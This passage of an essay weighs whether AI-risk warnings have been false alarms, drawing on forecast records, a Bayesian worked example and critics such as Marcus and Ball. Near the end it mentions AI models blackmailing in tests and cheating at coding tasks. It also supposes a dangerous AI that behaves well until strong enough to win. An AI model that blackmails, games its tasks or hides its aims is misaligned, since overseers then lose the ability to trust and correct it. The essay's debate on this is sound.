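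Critics can reply that older writing does contain definite forecasts. Garfinkel (2022) collected several by Eliezer Yudkowsky in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy the planet would arrive "no later than 2010". In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, "probably around 2008 or 2010". Both forecasts were wrong. Yudkowsky was only about 20 when he made the first, but Garfinkel thought it relevant because it closely resembles Yudkowsky's later belief that AI will almost certainly kill everyone. Garfinkel himself thinks the risk from AI deserves extremely serious attention.

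Defenders dispute the second premise, saying that some of the harms did occur, later or on a smaller scale, and that other warnings have not reached their deadlines. A list of past extinction warnings would consist entirely of misses even if the forecasters had judged the danger perfectly, because nobody would survive to record a correct one. This argument doesn't apply to lesser disasters. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, noted that prophecies of mass death have sometimes come true, as with the Second World War and AIDS.

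A stated probability also changes what counts as a failure. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on making AI systems behave as intended, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. If people are still alive in 2036, that would not by itself show that the estimate was wrong. Ball raised the better objection that nobody seemed curious how Hubinger had arrived at the number. A forecaster can explain that reasoning without waiting ten years for the outcome.

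### Whose forecasts were they?

Critics are often careless about the third premise. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, Jones (2026) accuses technology leaders of a long history of false alarms about AI, and also lists some of their other failed predictions. Bill Gates said in 2004 that spam would be gone in two years, Mark Zuckerberg promised that we would work and shop in the metaverse, and Elon Musk expected a man on Mars within ten years. These are good reasons to distrust executives promoting their plans, but they have no bearing on whether Hinton or a biosecurity researcher is right about AI.

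People have been misattributing AI forecasts for decades. Muehlhauser (2016) traced many famous forecasts to their original sources for Open Philanthropy. In 1970 Life magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years". Minsky vehemently denied saying it, and the article was unreliable in other ways, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". Herbert Simon did write in 1960 that machines would be capable of any human work within 20 years, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in jobs like operating earth-moving equipment.

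The famous optimists were not typical of their field either. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, only 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, and 42% thought it would take more than 50. Muehlhauser still concluded that the early optimism was real and excessive. Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40.

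Critics have a decent answer to the complaint about attribution, which is that people who worry about AI read one another, and newcomers often adopt the estimates of well-known figures. Garfinkel wrote about Yudkowsky for this reason. If 100 people believe the risk is high because Yudkowsky does, their agreement adds little to his opinion, and his mistakes are a reason to doubt all of them. But this applies only to borrowed opinions. The 27-year-old flaw that Anthropic's researchers reported in OpenBSD, for example, existed regardless of what Yudkowsky had written about nanotechnology.

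### Lists of misses and lists of hits

Even correctly attributed forecasts prove little if somebody chose them because they were wrong. Some people argued that AI would be safe because earlier fears, such as those about coffee, had come to nothing. Alexander replied that people had worried too little about tobacco, leaded petrol and the painkiller OxyContin. To draw a lesson from such cases, people would have to show that false alarms are more common than neglected dangers, and he doubted that anybody had done so or could.

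He admitted that people on his own side make the same mistake. Stuart Russell, for example, likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. That story about one mistaken sceptic is no better as evidence than a story about one mistaken alarmist.

One website's running tally shows how much a forecasting score depends on which forecasts are counted. By August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had graded five of the 12 forecasts in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) and marked only one correct, that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four misses were Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete, Amodei's that it would write 90% of code, Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and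 Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

The site logs the "loudest" predictions, which are presumably bolder than average, so its 20% figure is a poor estimate of how often these four men are right. The figure is an even poorer guide to warnings about weapons or elections, because all four misses are about how soon AI would be able to do people's work.

The grading also depends on judgement. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario, which said that AI systems would function more like employees in 2025. They rated that passage "fairly accurate". A grader who agreed with them might have counted Altman's prediction as correct, doubling the site's score.

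Defenders of warnings select their examples too. In *the doomers were right*, the blogger algon33 answers the claim that prophets of doom are always wrong by pointing to old warnings that held up. Readers can't tell from such a collection how many foolish fears it leaves out.

Garfinkel was more open than most about how the essay's examples were chosen, labelling them "cherry-picked" and later explaining that they were the first to come to mind. A critic replied that for people who break new ground "a mixed track record is the price of entry", because those with clean records have mostly never made a big claim. That is a good reason to read Yudkowsky's arguments, but as Garfinkel answered, a thinker's probability estimates do not deserve extra trust just because the ideas were original.

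Some critics try to avoid the problem by looking at all such fears together. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) argues that people have expected so many technological apocalypses, and spread the ideas in such similar ways, that a common pattern must be at work. This is a fair reason to start out sceptical of a new prediction. The article accepts, however, that the reasoning behind each prediction should be judged separately.

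### How much four misses should count

An example with invented numbers shows which of these disputes matter most. Suppose that reliable warners are right 30% of the time and unreliable ones 5%, and that before looking at a group's record we think it equally likely to be either kind. If the group then issues four warnings and all of them fail, the probability that it is reliable is

(0.5 × 0.7^4) / (0.5 × 0.7^4 + 0.5 × 0.95^4) ≈ 23%.

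A defender might object that two of the four warnings were precautions and should not count. Someone else might add a warning that came true. The table shows the effect of each change and how likely the group's next warning is to be right.

| Record | Chance the group is reliable | Chance its next warning is right |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50% | 17.5% |
| Four misses | 23% | 11% |
| Two misses | 35% | 14% |
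| Two misses and one hit | 77% | 24% |

Four misses reduce the credibility of the next warning by about two-fifths, which is a substantial discount but not a reason to ignore the warning. With an 11% chance that the warning is right, a precaution would still be worth taking if it prevented a loss more than about nine times its cost.

The result depends most on whether any warning counts as a hit. Each miss multiplies the odds that the group is reliable by 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74, while a hit multiplies them by 0.30/0.05, or 6, so it takes about six misses to cancel one hit. Even with all four misses counted, a single hit raises the probability that the group is reliable from 23% to 64%. In this example, whether Amodei's 2023 warning about cybersecurity counts as a hit matters much more than whether OpenAI made a forecast about GPT-2, which people argue about a great deal.

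A hit deserves that much credit only if the harm was hard to foresee. If it was so easy that reliable warners had a 90% chance of getting it right and unreliable ones 60%, the hit would multiply the odds by only 1.5, and the last row of the table would show 45% instead of 77%. OpenAI's expectation that people would use text generators for spam was easy to get right in this way.

The calculation also treats each failed warning as independent. Several people expected deepfakes to disrupt the 2024 elections for much the same reasons, so treating their predictions as separate failures would count one mistake several times.

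### What systematic scoring has found

A fair record requires forecasters to answer set questions before anyone knows the outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament like this in 2022 with 169 experts and superforecasters, and has scored the first 38 of its 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the average probability that each group gave to what happened.

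| Result that AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (broad multiple-choice exam) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better here, but perhaps only because specialists expect quick progress in their own fields. Climate specialists, for example, expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the typical individual did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

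Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts from the previous 18 months, including his own. Benjamin Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that encourages people to work on AI risk. Superforecasters and the public had greatly underestimated progress. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, which was more than most people expected. The best score had reached 94% by September.

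The biggest surprise was in research mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve a famous open problem, and their median answer was about 2054. AI appears to have solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Eric Schmidt was among the few who had predicted this progress, and Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy". Anyone who applied the critics' argument consistently would now have to trust Schmidt more than Marcus about mathematics, while still distrusting Schmidt about elections.

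Some people in AI safety did expect AI to improve faster than it has. Lifland and Kokotajlo found in February 2026 that AI was improving at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, and they raised their estimate to about 75% in July. OpenAI's revenue, however, exceeded the scenario's figure, reaching an annual rate of about $20 billion instead of $18 billion. They and Todd were grading their own work, but anyone can check most of the scores and sales figures they used.

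### Progress and harm

These records contradict the claim that people worried about AI always exaggerate what it can do. They do not show who is right about harm, because a forecaster can predict capabilities well and harm badly. The Forecasting Research Institute checked whether accuracy on the short-term questions correlated with views about catastrophes by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so neither side can say that the better forecasters agree with it.

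In 2025, AI beat expectations on one written test after another, but it gave novices in Active Site's laboratory less help than forecasters had predicted. Todd and most other forecasters underestimated the technology but correctly expected it to have no large effects on economic output or employment by now.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will gain some dangerous ability, a 10% chance that someone will then try to use it, and a 20% chance that defences will fail. The overall risk is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1%. If AI was certain to gain the ability, the first estimate was too low by a factor of two, and everyone will find out when the model appears. But the second estimate could be too high by a factor of ten, with a true chance of only 1%, and no test of the model would reveal the error.

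### The best case for a discount

Critics have a stronger case when they attack how people warn about AI than when they count failed predictions. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus argues that people who wanted to slow AI down have sped it up. He says they gave AI companies free publicity by insisting that artificial general intelligence was close, and helped persuade the White House that language models were vital to the nation. He expects a "boy-who-cried wolf situation" when such a system does arrive. He also quotes the writer Casey Mock, who called the doomers' forecasts "nearly without exception, wrong", which is far too sweeping a description of their forecasts of progress.

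Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, adds that investors "toss in billions more" each time somebody says AI will kill everyone. Sales are a simpler explanation for the investment, since OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year by July 2026. A true warning would also bring the companies publicity, so his point is a reason to speak carefully and has little to do with whether the danger is real. Marcus wants much more work on AI safety and thinks even 10 or 20 years would not be long to prepare. He mainly discounts the predicted dates and the talk of extinction.

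Marcus's point about expertise is stronger. People at AI companies know how their models work, but he sees less reason to think they understand the rest of the world. That includes how wars work, though their scenarios assume a war between humans and machines. This is a good reason to give an engineer's estimate of extinction risk less weight than their estimate of what next year's model will do.

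Other critics complain that some warnings can never be proved wrong. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current training methods will give AI systems alien goals, and that such systems will kill everyone once they are powerful enough. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who run a start-up that aims to automate work, respond in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that a theory with no testable predictions about earlier systems is "functionally unfalsifiable". Yudkowsky and Soares had listed misbehaviour by existing models, such as blackmail in tests and cheating at coding tasks, but Barnett and colleagues reply that these are recognisably human faults and not evidence of alien goals.

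The critics also observed that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. But they can't use this to refute a theory they also call unfalsifiable. If a dangerous AI would behave well until it was strong enough to win, it would look the same today as a safe one, so good behaviour would be little evidence for either side.

However, that leaves very little to support near-certainty. According to Garfinkel, Yudkowsky's estimate of the chance of doom rose from around 50% in the early 2010s to almost 100% by 2022. Critics can fairly ask which observations led him to raise it.

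The third complaint is about money. The argument intensified in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Ball and Marcus both accepted that Coxon was sincere, though Ball thought such alarm could work as "a kind of salesmanship" for the companies. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball argues that the industry has spent years teaching the public to assume that the people who make AI know best.

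Sincere people can still be biased, so it is reasonable to discount what they say about their own products. But bias can at most make a warning worthless as evidence. If a company were 90% likely to call its model dangerous whether or not it was, its warning should leave our estimate of the danger unchanged.

### A deadline for the charge

In January 2025, the defender who had asked for failed predictions conceded that it would be fair to say the safety community had cried wolf if AI capable of disempowering humanity did not emerge within ten years at most, that is, by early 2035.

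In one respect, the writer concedes more than necessary. The writer thought superintelligence within ten years only "more likely than not", and forecasts made with that little confidence often fail. If superintelligence hasn't arrived by 2035, that would count much less against the writer than against people who were nearly certain.

But the test covers only what AI can do. If a sufficiently powerful system appeared in 2030 and did no harm for the next five years, the safety community would pass the test, even though the disaster it feared had not happened. To make the prediction of harm testable too, its members would have to say in advance how many years such systems must run safely before they would admit they were wrong.
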